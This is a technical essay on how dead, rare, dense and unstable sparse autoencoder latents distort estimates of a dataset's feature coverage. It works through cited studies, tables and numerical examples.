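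A TopK SAE has to drop latents when new ones enter, but most of the SAEs in this study have no fixed limit, so that limit can't be the main cause of the losses. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be enough to explain them either, since Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce it, showed similar losses. Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers, and most of those had scores near zero on the noun, which suggests that they had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

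Adding an adjective changes the meaning slightly, so these figures don't measure sensitivity to paraphrases. They also cover only the noun. A latent that stops activating there could still be active elsewhere in the text, and max pooling would count it as present. But the figures show that one mention of a shovel can fail to activate many of the latents that another mention activates.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small edits to punctuation or wording with larger changes around a request, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper. They used 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs for eight language models. In every SAE, the larger changes had a stronger recurring effect on latents.

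Many of these changes were also predictable. The latents that Mei and Ma selected for consistent responses moved in the same direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents. Mei and Ma measured changes in strength, so their results don't show what share of latents switch off. But if a format consistently weakens a latent, adding more texts in that format won't reliably remove the false gap. An anchor made of conversations and a dataset made of exam questions might differ in coverage partly because of their format.

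### How sparsity changes what a latent represents

The sparsity setting also affects which directions the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with synthetic data containing 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features.

Mixing lowers the reconstruction error, as feature hedging does in narrow dictionaries. With both SAEs limited to five active latents at a time, the one with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, while the one with the correct latents had an error of 4.88.

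Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, mentioning Harry Potter would lower that latent's score. A text that compares Harry Potter with a French poem might then fail to activate the latent, which would create a false gap in coverage.

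Too high an L0 also causes mixtures, because it gives the SAE several equally good ways to reconstruct the data. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about a similar experiment with 20 features, reports that too low an L0 damaged the latents for frequent features first, while too high an L0 did more harm to those for infrequent features. Raising $k$ to make latents activate more easily could therefore damage the latents for infrequent features, which are the most likely to appear in a list of gaps.

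Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it at about 200 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, based on how strongly the SAE's directions overlap with arbitrary activations. Small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers at about that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the one used for FAC has $k = 20$. The best value may differ for that SAE's model, layer and width, but 20 is low enough that mixed latents are a reasonable concern.

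Li and colleagues tested three values of $k$ at a fixed width of 65,536.

| $k$ | Average active latents | Reconstruction error | Toxicity score after training (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.80 | 0.1819 | 61.62 |
| 20 | 19.41 | 0.1591 | 62.60 |
| 40 | 37.68 | 0.1378 | 62.89 |

The toxicity score rises by only 1.27 points, so the method for writing training data seems robust to different sparsity settings. As with their width test, Li and colleagues don't report coverage or missing latents at each setting.

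Coverage could change much more. The average latent is active on 3.8 times as many tokens at $k = 40$ as at $k = 10$. Suppose the share of texts that activate a given latent grows by the same factor, from 0.5% to 1.9%. The latent's chance of activating at least once in 200 random texts then rises from 63% to 98%. The anchor data would also activate more latents at $k = 40$, so the coverage percentage might rise by less than this or even fall.

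### False gaps in a small dataset

Suppose a latent activates on a fraction $S = 0.5$ of the texts that express its concept, whatever their wording. If a dataset contains $m$ such texts and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the latent activates on none of them, and so counts as missing, is $(1-S)^m$. This is 50% for one text, 25% for two and 3% for five.

An analyst usually doesn't know how many relevant texts a dataset contains. If 1% of the texts in a source express the concept, a random sample of 200 has an 86.6% chance of including at least one. But the latent activates on only 0.5% of texts, so its chance of activating at least once is 63.3%:

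| Outcome for a sample of 200 texts | Probability |
|---|---|
| The latent activates | 63.3% |
| The concept is present but the latent doesn't activate | 23.3% |
| The concept is absent | 13.4% |

The latent is missing in 36.7% of samples, and the concept is present in nearly two thirds of those. With 500 texts, the latent is missing in only 8.2% of samples, but the concept is present in about 92% of those. In a larger sample, the latent is therefore less likely to be missing, but when it is, this is more likely to be a false sign that the concept is absent.

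A large anchor makes such errors more likely because it usually contains some wording that activates the latent, which puts the latent in the reference set.

If the five texts are near-copies, the chance of a false gap stays close to 50% instead of falling to 3%. False gaps are also more common when sensitivity varies between latents. If half of the latents activate on 90% of relevant texts and the other half on 10%, average sensitivity is still 0.5, but about 30% of the latents will activate on none of five independent texts and wrongly appear missing.

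## How do dead, rare and dense features affect the total?

Dead, rare and dense features change the denominator of a coverage estimate. Every dictionary has some latents that few or no texts activate, and usually a small number that almost every text activates. Counting them all gives a different estimate from leaving some out, even with the same texts, SAE and cutoff.

This example uses invented counts for an SAE with 10,000 latents. Dataset A is a small set of texts written for one task, and dataset B is a broader mixture. The table gives strict coverage for four reference sets.

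| Reference set | Latents in the set | Dataset A activates | Dataset B activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 10,000 | 2,400 (24%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Alive on a large corpus | 8,000 | 2,400 (30%) | 3,000 (37.5%) |
| Active in the anchor data | 4,000 | 2,200 (55%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| Active in the anchor data and relevant to the task | 400 | 180 (45%) | 120 (30%) |

Dataset A's coverage ranges from 24% to 55%, and its number of gaps from 7,600 to 220, depending on which latents are counted. Leaving out the dead latents multiplies both datasets' coverage by 1.25 and can't change their ranking, because neither dataset activates a dead latent. Restricting the count to the anchor data reverses the ranking, because many of the latents that only dataset B activates lie outside that set. Someone assembling a general corpus might reasonably count all 8,000 live latents, but that leaves dataset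 A with 5,600 gaps, a list too long to be of much use to someone writing texts for a safety dataset.

### Dead latents

Coverage of the whole dictionary can't exceed the share of latents that are alive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites an SAE from 2024 with 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. No dataset could have covered more than about 35% of that dictionary. FAC avoids this problem because its total includes only latents that are active in the anchor data, which excludes dead ones.

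A latent stays dead because training stops adjusting it. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that a latent gets no gradient if its score is negative on every input. In a TopK SAE, a latent with positive scores can also be dead if it never ranks among the top $k$.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many deaths to the moment before training starts. In some models, a few coordinates of the activation are large and nearly constant on every token. A latent's score then has a fixed part and a part that varies with the text:

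$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the mean activation. If the fixed part is very negative, no text can raise the score above zero. If it is slightly positive, TopK may still always select latents with larger fixed parts instead. Those latents fire on nearly everything, so the same offset can produce both dead and dense latents.

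The formula that Simon and colleagues derive also shows how "dead" depends on the sample size. For a randomly initialised encoder, the chance that a latent's score is negative on all $N$ sampled tokens is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\gamma$ is the size of the mean activation relative to its typical variation. At $\gamma = 5$, this gives 27% for 1,000 tokens, 20% for 100,000 and 15% for 10 million. The latents are the same in each case, but a larger sample finds more of them alive.

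Training revives many dead latents. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents for every language model they tried, but for many protein and vision models, most latents stayed dead even with the best settings. Subtracting the mean activation before training prevents the deaths that this offset causes.

Another common remedy is the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced. It trains latents that haven't fired for a set number of tokens to reconstruct the error left by the live latents, which gives the inactive latents a gradient again. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests SAEs for Qwen3-8B with and without this loss, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does the same with SAEs for text embeddings used in medical search. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports on dead latents only for SAEs trained with the loss.

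| Study | SAE | Dead without the loss | Dead with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | Qwen3-8B, three layers | 61% to 83% | About 0% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings, $k = 64$ | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings, $k = 128$ | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 latents | — | At most 0.02% |

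Dead latents should make little difference to coverage with a recent, well-trained SAE for a language model, but they can matter a great deal with older or poorly tuned ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that 10% to 50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead.

### Dead or only rare?

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts a latent as dead if the SAE selected it on none of the last 10 million activations. A shorter window would count more latents as dead. If tokens are independent, a latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of a million tokens, but almost no chance of not firing in 10 million. *SynthSAEBench* found that, at low L0, latents its test classed as dead still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the window to detect.

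Other definitions count a latent as dead if it fires below a minimum rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives 0.01% of the time as an example and says the threshold should depend on the setting. With $k = 20$, even the average latent falls below that rate once a dictionary has more than 200,000 latents. A fixed threshold would then remove most of a wide dictionary from the reference set, including latents that work as intended.

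*ConceptGuard* (2025), a study of jailbreak detection, filters latents by activation strength instead. It discards every latent whose mean activation over the dataset is 0.005 or less, which leaves 473 of 8,192. A latent that reaches 2 on one token in 500 and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.004, so it would count as dead under this rule. A dataset that activated 400 of the remaining 473 latents would cover 85% of them but only 5% of the whole dictionary.

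### Rare latents

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity only for latents with at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. They also required a latent to fire on at least 90% of those examples after they had cut each one down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. In Gemma Scope SAEs, they excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. In a set of smaller SAEs, they excluded an average of 35%.

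The minimum of 15 examples in 2 million tokens removes latents that fire on fewer than about one token in 133,000. The average latent in the main SAE, which has a million latents, fires about 200 times in 2 million tokens, far above that minimum. But a few very frequent latents can keep the average high while most latents fire much less often.

The test on shortened examples removes latents that seem to need a longer context. Such latents could create false gaps in a dataset of short prompts, because a latent that does not activate on shortened versions of its best examples may also not activate on a short text about the same subject. An anchor made of long conversations would still put these latents in the reference set.

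Suppose half of the 8,000 live latents in the opening example are rare, and dataset A activates 2,150 of the common ones and 250 of the rare ones. It then covers 54% of the common latents, 6% of the rare ones and 30% overall. Dropping the rare latents would raise the reported coverage from 30% to 54%, but it would also remove the latents most likely to represent unusual behaviours, which developers are often looking for.

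Rare latents are also less trustworthy because an SAE learns each from few examples. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that infrequent activation slows ordinary dictionary learning. They derive a correction that gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On synthetic data, an SAE with this correction detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. In an ordinary SAE, the direction of a missing rare latent may never have converged on the concept in the latent's description.

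### Dense latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. If tokens were independent, the chance that such a latent never fires in a 178-token text would be less than 1 in 100 million. Almost any dataset therefore covers all the dense latents, which raises every coverage score.

Dense latents usually raise coverage only slightly when an analyst counts just whether each latent is present. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens starting with a particular letter. These were 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents. If a dataset covers 30% of the other latents, including the dense ones raises its coverage by less than half a point. The effect is larger in a small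 reference set. If 40 of the 400 relevant latents in the opening example were dense, excluding them would lower dataset A's coverage from 45% to 39%.

To test whether dense latents are an artefact of training, as researchers have suspected, Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense latents span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

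Many dense latents also have an identifiable role. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, some separate nouns and verbs from function words, and some help regulate how uncertain the model is about the next token. However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The case for leaving even meaningful dense latents out of a coverage estimate is that datasets tend to cover them anyway. For example, every dataset with sentences covers sentence position.

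Some dense latents in the middle layers are especially hard to interpret as coverage because they seem to follow whatever topic is current, so an active one doesn't show which concept the dataset contains. One pair appeared to track casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When the researchers used such latents to steer the model's writing, a language model could usually match the result to topics from the same text. When it was given topics from other texts, it rated 53% to 80% of cases unclear.

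Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so one property can count twice. Dorrell explains this with a single variable that an SAE must encode using nonnegative activations. The best dictionary uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise uses two, one for values on each side of the median.

Automatic descriptions of these latents can also be poor. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a latent that fires on 99.3% of samples and whose description predicts its activations with an F1 score of only 0.40. A judge that relies on such a description has little basis for deciding whether the latent is relevant to a task.

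### Massive activations and weighted coverage

Some latents fire on only a few tokens but in every text. They respond to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often including the first token of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these activations in ten language models. At the middle layers, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

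An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. TopK training does not favor the first solution, so each training run produces a different set of latents. These sets contained 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of the live ones. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents either belonged to these sets or were at least slightly aligned with the direction.

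Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 on average had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They then removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back after reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The share across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the method makes the most important latents more reproducible but doesn't stabilize the whole list of gaps.

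A presence count treats these latents like any others, so 1% of the dictionary can add at most one percentage point to coverage. Weighting by activation strength could give them much more influence. Suppose 100 latents in a dictionary of 10,000 each have an average strength of 100, and the rest each have an average strength of 1. A dataset activates all 100 strong latents and 30% of the others. If it activated only 15% of the others, coverage would fall from about 31% to 16% by presence count, but only from about 65% to 58% when weighted by strength.

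| Coverage of the other 9,900 latents | Counting presence | Weighting by strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.7% | 65.2% |
| 15% | 15.9% | 57.7% |

Bohacek and colleagues' relative score has a similar weakness, and a few concepts do dominate its average. One of the top ten is labeled "New conversation or topic segment boundary marker", which could partly reflect massive activations at the start of a text. If a few latents like this supplied half of each benchmark's total activation, removing them would double every other latent's score. A latent at 0.004, which currently counts as missing, would rise to 0.008 and pass the cutoff of about 0.0067.

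Strength weighting changed FAC by only about two points in Li and colleagues' test, but their reference set contained only latents relevant to toxicity, which probably excludes most of the strong ones. Their pooling rule also helps exclude strong latents, because it skips the chat template at the start of each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share remains at 99.7%, so the same step wouldn't be enough.

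For an existing SAE, an analyst can leave out latents that point partly along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine similarity to that direction was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of live latents. Of the 50 most important latents that remained, 77.5% to 96% had a match in another run.

Massive activations can also make it harder to notice that a dictionary lacks some concepts. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A concept in that unexplained part may have no latent, and then no choice of denominator can include it.

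### Which latents are relevant?

A relevance filter often reduces the denominator the most. Bohacek and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that the share of relevant latents varied widely between them, both in the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, with about 45,000 labelled latents, and in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, with about 16,000.

| Dictionary | Smallest relevant share | Largest relevant share |
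|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.2% (about 1,300 latents) | 53.1% (about 8,700 latents) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% (about 2,200 latents) | 34.5% (about 15,600 latents) |

WinoGrande has the smallest share in both dictionaries. Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, has the largest with the Gemma dictionary, and Vectara has the largest with the Llama one. The denominator can therefore differ about sevenfold between benchmarks within each dictionary, and the order of the benchmarks differs between the two dictionaries.

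The size of the reference set also depends on which grades the filter accepts. Li and colleagues keep latents graded "Maybe", and dropping them would make the set smaller. The number of latents in each grade varies between language models. For toxicity, Mistral-7B-Instruct activated the most latents in all three grades, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct activated the fewest graded "Yes". Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in safety training, but each model has its own SAE, so differences between the dictionaries may also contribute.

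### What happens when the relevance labels are wrong?

In the test by Li and colleagues, flipping 10% of the relevance labels reduced coverage to 77.1% and left a missing set with a Jaccard similarity of 82.1% to the original. Flipping 20% reduced coverage to 72.9% and the similarity to 66.5%.

These figures are consistent with one-for-one replacement. If 43 of the 214 missing latents leave the list and 43 others join it, the old and new lists share 171 of 257 distinct latents, or 66.5%. If 21 are replaced, the lists share 193 of 235, or 82.1%.

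Real labelling errors needn't balance in this way. In the opening example, 400 of the 4,000 latents active in the anchor data are relevant. A judge who mislabels 20% of each kind would keep 320 relevant latents but add 720 irrelevant ones. If dataset A covers each kind at the same rate as before, its coverage rises from 45% to about 53%, and the old and new missing sets have a Jaccard similarity of only 33%. Label noise can raise coverage as well as lower it, and it can make the list of gaps less accurate than the published test suggests.

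A human audit suggests that GPT-4o mini doesn't grade irrelevant latents as relevant on that scale. For each of three tasks, two annotators checked a random sample of the latents it had graded as relevant. They agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant and that 4% to 6% were not. The remaining 9% to 11% were unclear or in dispute. But the annotators saw the same ten text spans per latent as the model, so they couldn't tell whether a latent also fires on something else.

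Errors in the descriptions can reduce coverage without changing the reference set. Li and colleagues replaced 20% of the latents' summaries with summaries of other latents. The missing set stayed the same, but coverage fell to 70.6%, lower than with 20% of the labels flipped, because the new summaries described the wrong concepts.

The audit also covered only latents that GPT-4o mini had accepted. A relevant latent that it wrongly rejected would be missing from the numerator, the denominator and the list of gaps.

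## Does the gap survive another layer or another training run?

Only some of the gaps found in one training run are likely to appear in another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and the average latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Less is known about whether gaps persist across layers, because the coverage studies that tried several layers compared the models they trained, not the latents that were missing.

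### What an SAE can find at each layer

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the vector it receives from the layer before, so a direction present at layer 10 can still be present at layer 16 unless a layer in between cancels it. But the mix of information in the vector changes with depth. Early layers mostly represent the token and its neighbours. Deeper layers tend to represent properties of a whole sentence or discussion, as Bohacek and colleagues note. Near the output, the vector becomes specialised for predicting the next token, which is one reason Li and colleagues chose a layer halfway through the model.

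A dataset can therefore have a gap at one layer and not at another. Suppose an early layer has one latent for exams and one for cheating, while a middle layer has a latent for requests to cheat in an exam. A dataset with a revision timetable and a story about an unfaithful husband covers both early latents but misses the middle one. Near the output, the most similar latent might respond wherever a refusal is likely to follow, so any harmful request in the dataset would close the gap.

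Some behaviour may have no latent of its own at any single layer because the model computes it across several layers. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains their small gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Test | Gain for Llama | Gain for Mistral | Gain for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.75 points | 1.51 points | 0.31 points |
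| LiveCodeBench | None | 1.53 points | 0.76 points |

The explanation is plausible, but these results don't test it, because there is no version of the method that uses several layers. The gains are also hard to distinguish from noise. The LiveCodeBench scores before and after training all match whole numbers of problems out of 131, so the largest gain would be two problems. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, the largest gain is about one standard error.

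### Tests at more than one layer

Yang and colleagues compared SAEs for layers 29 and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the accuracy of the models they later trained. Both layers are close to the output, so we could infer little about the middle of the model even if the two layers agreed perfectly.

Li and colleagues covered a wider range, with SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24. Reconstruction error stayed highest at layer 8, and they infer that early activations are harder to compress into a dictionary of the same size. Layer 16 gave a toxicity score 3.46 points higher than layer 24. How much that difference matters depends on how they trained the classifier, which they don't specify for this comparison. The score at layer 16 has a standard deviation of 4.41 points when training also adjusts the model through small added matrices, but 0.49 when it changes only the classifier's final layer.

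Neither study compares the missing sets at different layers. Similar scores across layers wouldn't show that the sets match, just as similar scores across dictionary widths wouldn't. In the steering tasks, Li and colleagues found the missing latents at layer 16 but steered the model at layer 12.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer indirect evidence from GPT-2. For each latent, they looked for one with a similar direction at the next layer. Most of the latents with a match also reappeared across training runs. A gap that depends on the training run is therefore probably fragile across layers too, although they compared only neighbouring layers and didn't check whether matched latents activate on the same texts.

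### Ninety-six runs of the same SAE

Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents one to one between the dictionaries of SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, including the starting weights. They found that these SAEs can learn substantially different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the overlap was sometimes as low as 30%.

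A single overlap figure doesn't identify which latents are reliable, so Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a probability for each one. Their main experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, on layer 7 of GPT-2. Every run read the same billion tokens in the same order. They then compared one SAE with the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

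Here, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $d_j^{(s)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $s$. A cosine of 0.7 means the two directions are within about 46 degrees of each other. The rule lets several latents share one match, but a strict one-to-one rule gave almost the same result.

The average of 0.75 includes two distinct groups of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable, though the figures varied slightly between experiments.

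Suppose two runs each produce a list of 214 missing latents, and 75% of each list has a match on the other. The lists then share about 160 of 268 distinct latents, a Jaccard similarity of 60%. This is optimistic for a typical list, because two latents can match in direction without both being missing. Each run learns its own encoder, so the matched latent may activate on a text where the original doesn't.

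### What the unstable latents represent

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them also had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. But less reproducible directions can still help with reconstruction. When the researchers built an SAE from latents that reappeared relatively often and trained it further, some of its latents shifted towards directions that reappear less often.

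The descriptions of the two groups also differ. Among latents with accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responds to "Tor" at the start of words, and one stable latent responds to "no longer" and similar expressions. In a test of 100 latents, half of them unstable, GPT-5 identified the correct group from the description alone 88 times.

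However, a convincing description isn't enough to show that a latent will reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the resulting latents were stable, but many had descriptions that predicted their activations well.

As a group, unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change, so they aren't just noise. Two maps of a town can likewise locate every house using axes that point in different directions. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents in other runs nearly as well as for its own.

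To check that this could happen with known features, the researchers built a synthetic dataset with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The SAEs also recovered the plane, but the 20 features within it reappeared about 25% of the time.

This instability could create or remove a gap even if the dictionary as a whole can still represent the same things. Suppose one run has separate latents for surnames starting with "Mc" and with "El", while another divides the same names by length. A dataset with no "Mc" names has a gap in the first run but may have none in the second.

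### How width, layer and sparsity affect instability

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on three language models. The table gives the percentage of latents that were unstable at three dictionary widths.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
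| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

In every model, the widest dictionary was less unstable than the narrowest at the earliest layer and more unstable at the latest layer. The size of the effect is hard to predict. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, nearly half the latents in the widest dictionary were unstable, compared with 5% in a GPT-2 dictionary of the same width and layer. None of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model behind most published coverage figures.

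A higher $k$ also made the latents less reproducible. On layer 7 of GPT-2, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% at $k = 32$ to 11.8% at $k = 80$, even as reconstruction improved. Raising $k$ to improve reconstruction may therefore make the list of gaps less repeatable.

### Missing latents are probably less reproducible than average

A small dataset is most likely to miss rare latents, and rare latents are less likely to reappear in another training run, so the latents on a list of gaps are probably less reproducible than the dictionary's average latent. None of these studies measured how often missing latents reappear.

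The best support comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they activate. The last column of the table adds an estimate of the probability that a latent in the middle of each group is missing from 200 texts of 178 tokens each, assuming independent tokens.

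| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine similarity between runs | Chance of being missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 98% |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 67% |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | About 0% |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | About 0% |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | About 0% |

By this estimate, the 200 texts would miss about 1,820 latents, with an average similarity between runs of 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the whole dictionary. The difference is moderate, but similarity varies widely among rare latents, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the second group. Some gaps would therefore reappear almost exactly in another run, while others would have no recognisable counterpart.

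### Can better training make the runs agree?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers can achieve consistent dictionaries and should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the result:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|$$

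Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are decoder directions, $M$ is a one-to-one pairing, and $n$ is the number of latents. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

This figure is an average similarity across pairs of latents, not the percentage of latents that are shared. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair is fairly similar, or that most pairs are nearly identical and the rest are unrelated. Song and colleagues also tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest consistency, so the result shows the consistency that careful tuning can achieve, not that of a typical public SAE.

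The latents' descriptions show the effect on named gaps more clearly. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. In a sample of these pairs, a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were, giving an average of 8.28 out of 10. In each group of less similar pairs, the average was 4.12 or lower. So for roughly one latent in six, the counterpart in another run would probably have a noticeably different description.

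Under one theorem, two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents, if they reconstruct the data perfectly and their encoders recover the right latents. But the theorem relies on a special set of $k\binom{W}{k}^2$ examples, where $W$ is the dictionary width. For the SAEs in the main GPT-2 experiment, that is more than $10^{360}$ examples. Song and colleagues therefore treat high consistency on real models as an empirical result, not one that the theorem guarantees.

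Dictionaries that accurately recover the true features can still differ from each other. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. When several latents can represent the same feature, each run may learn a different one.

The studies' results also conflict on which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were more consistent than ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU was more consistent than TopK at similar sparsity on GPT-2, with 0.3% of latents unstable for ReLU and 9.8% for TopK, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). The studies used different language models, measures and tuning, so an analyst can't assume that either type will give a more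 repeatable list of gaps.

### The amount of data used to train the SAE

An SAE's reconstruction can become accurate long before its latents stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but the individual latents were not. The table gives the percentage of latents that matched a reference latent, with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

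| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

A looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder give the same counterpart, matched 83% of BatchTopK latents at 50 million tokens. But a counterpart found this way can have a completely different meaning. In one moderately similar ReLU pair, the smaller SAE's latent was described as covering medical topics such as cancer, and the other as covering mathematical expressions and code. If a dataset lacked medical texts, medicine might appear in the list of gaps with one SAE but not the other.

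Two of the three published example pairs have the same latent index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. If so, SAEs with different starting weights might match even less often.

More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Li and colleagues trained the SAE behind FAC on about 113 million distinct tokens, three times each. Its reconstruction error doesn't measure how many of its 65,536 latents would reappear if Li and colleagues trained it again.

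### SAEs trained on different texts

The directions an SAE learns depend on the kind of text it is trained on as well as the amount. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on five collections of text and compared every pair. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair. Principal components, an older way to find the main directions in data, matched far less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. In many pairs, though, most of the SAE directions had no match. These SAEs encode whole-text embeddings from two other models, so the percentages may not carry over to token activations.

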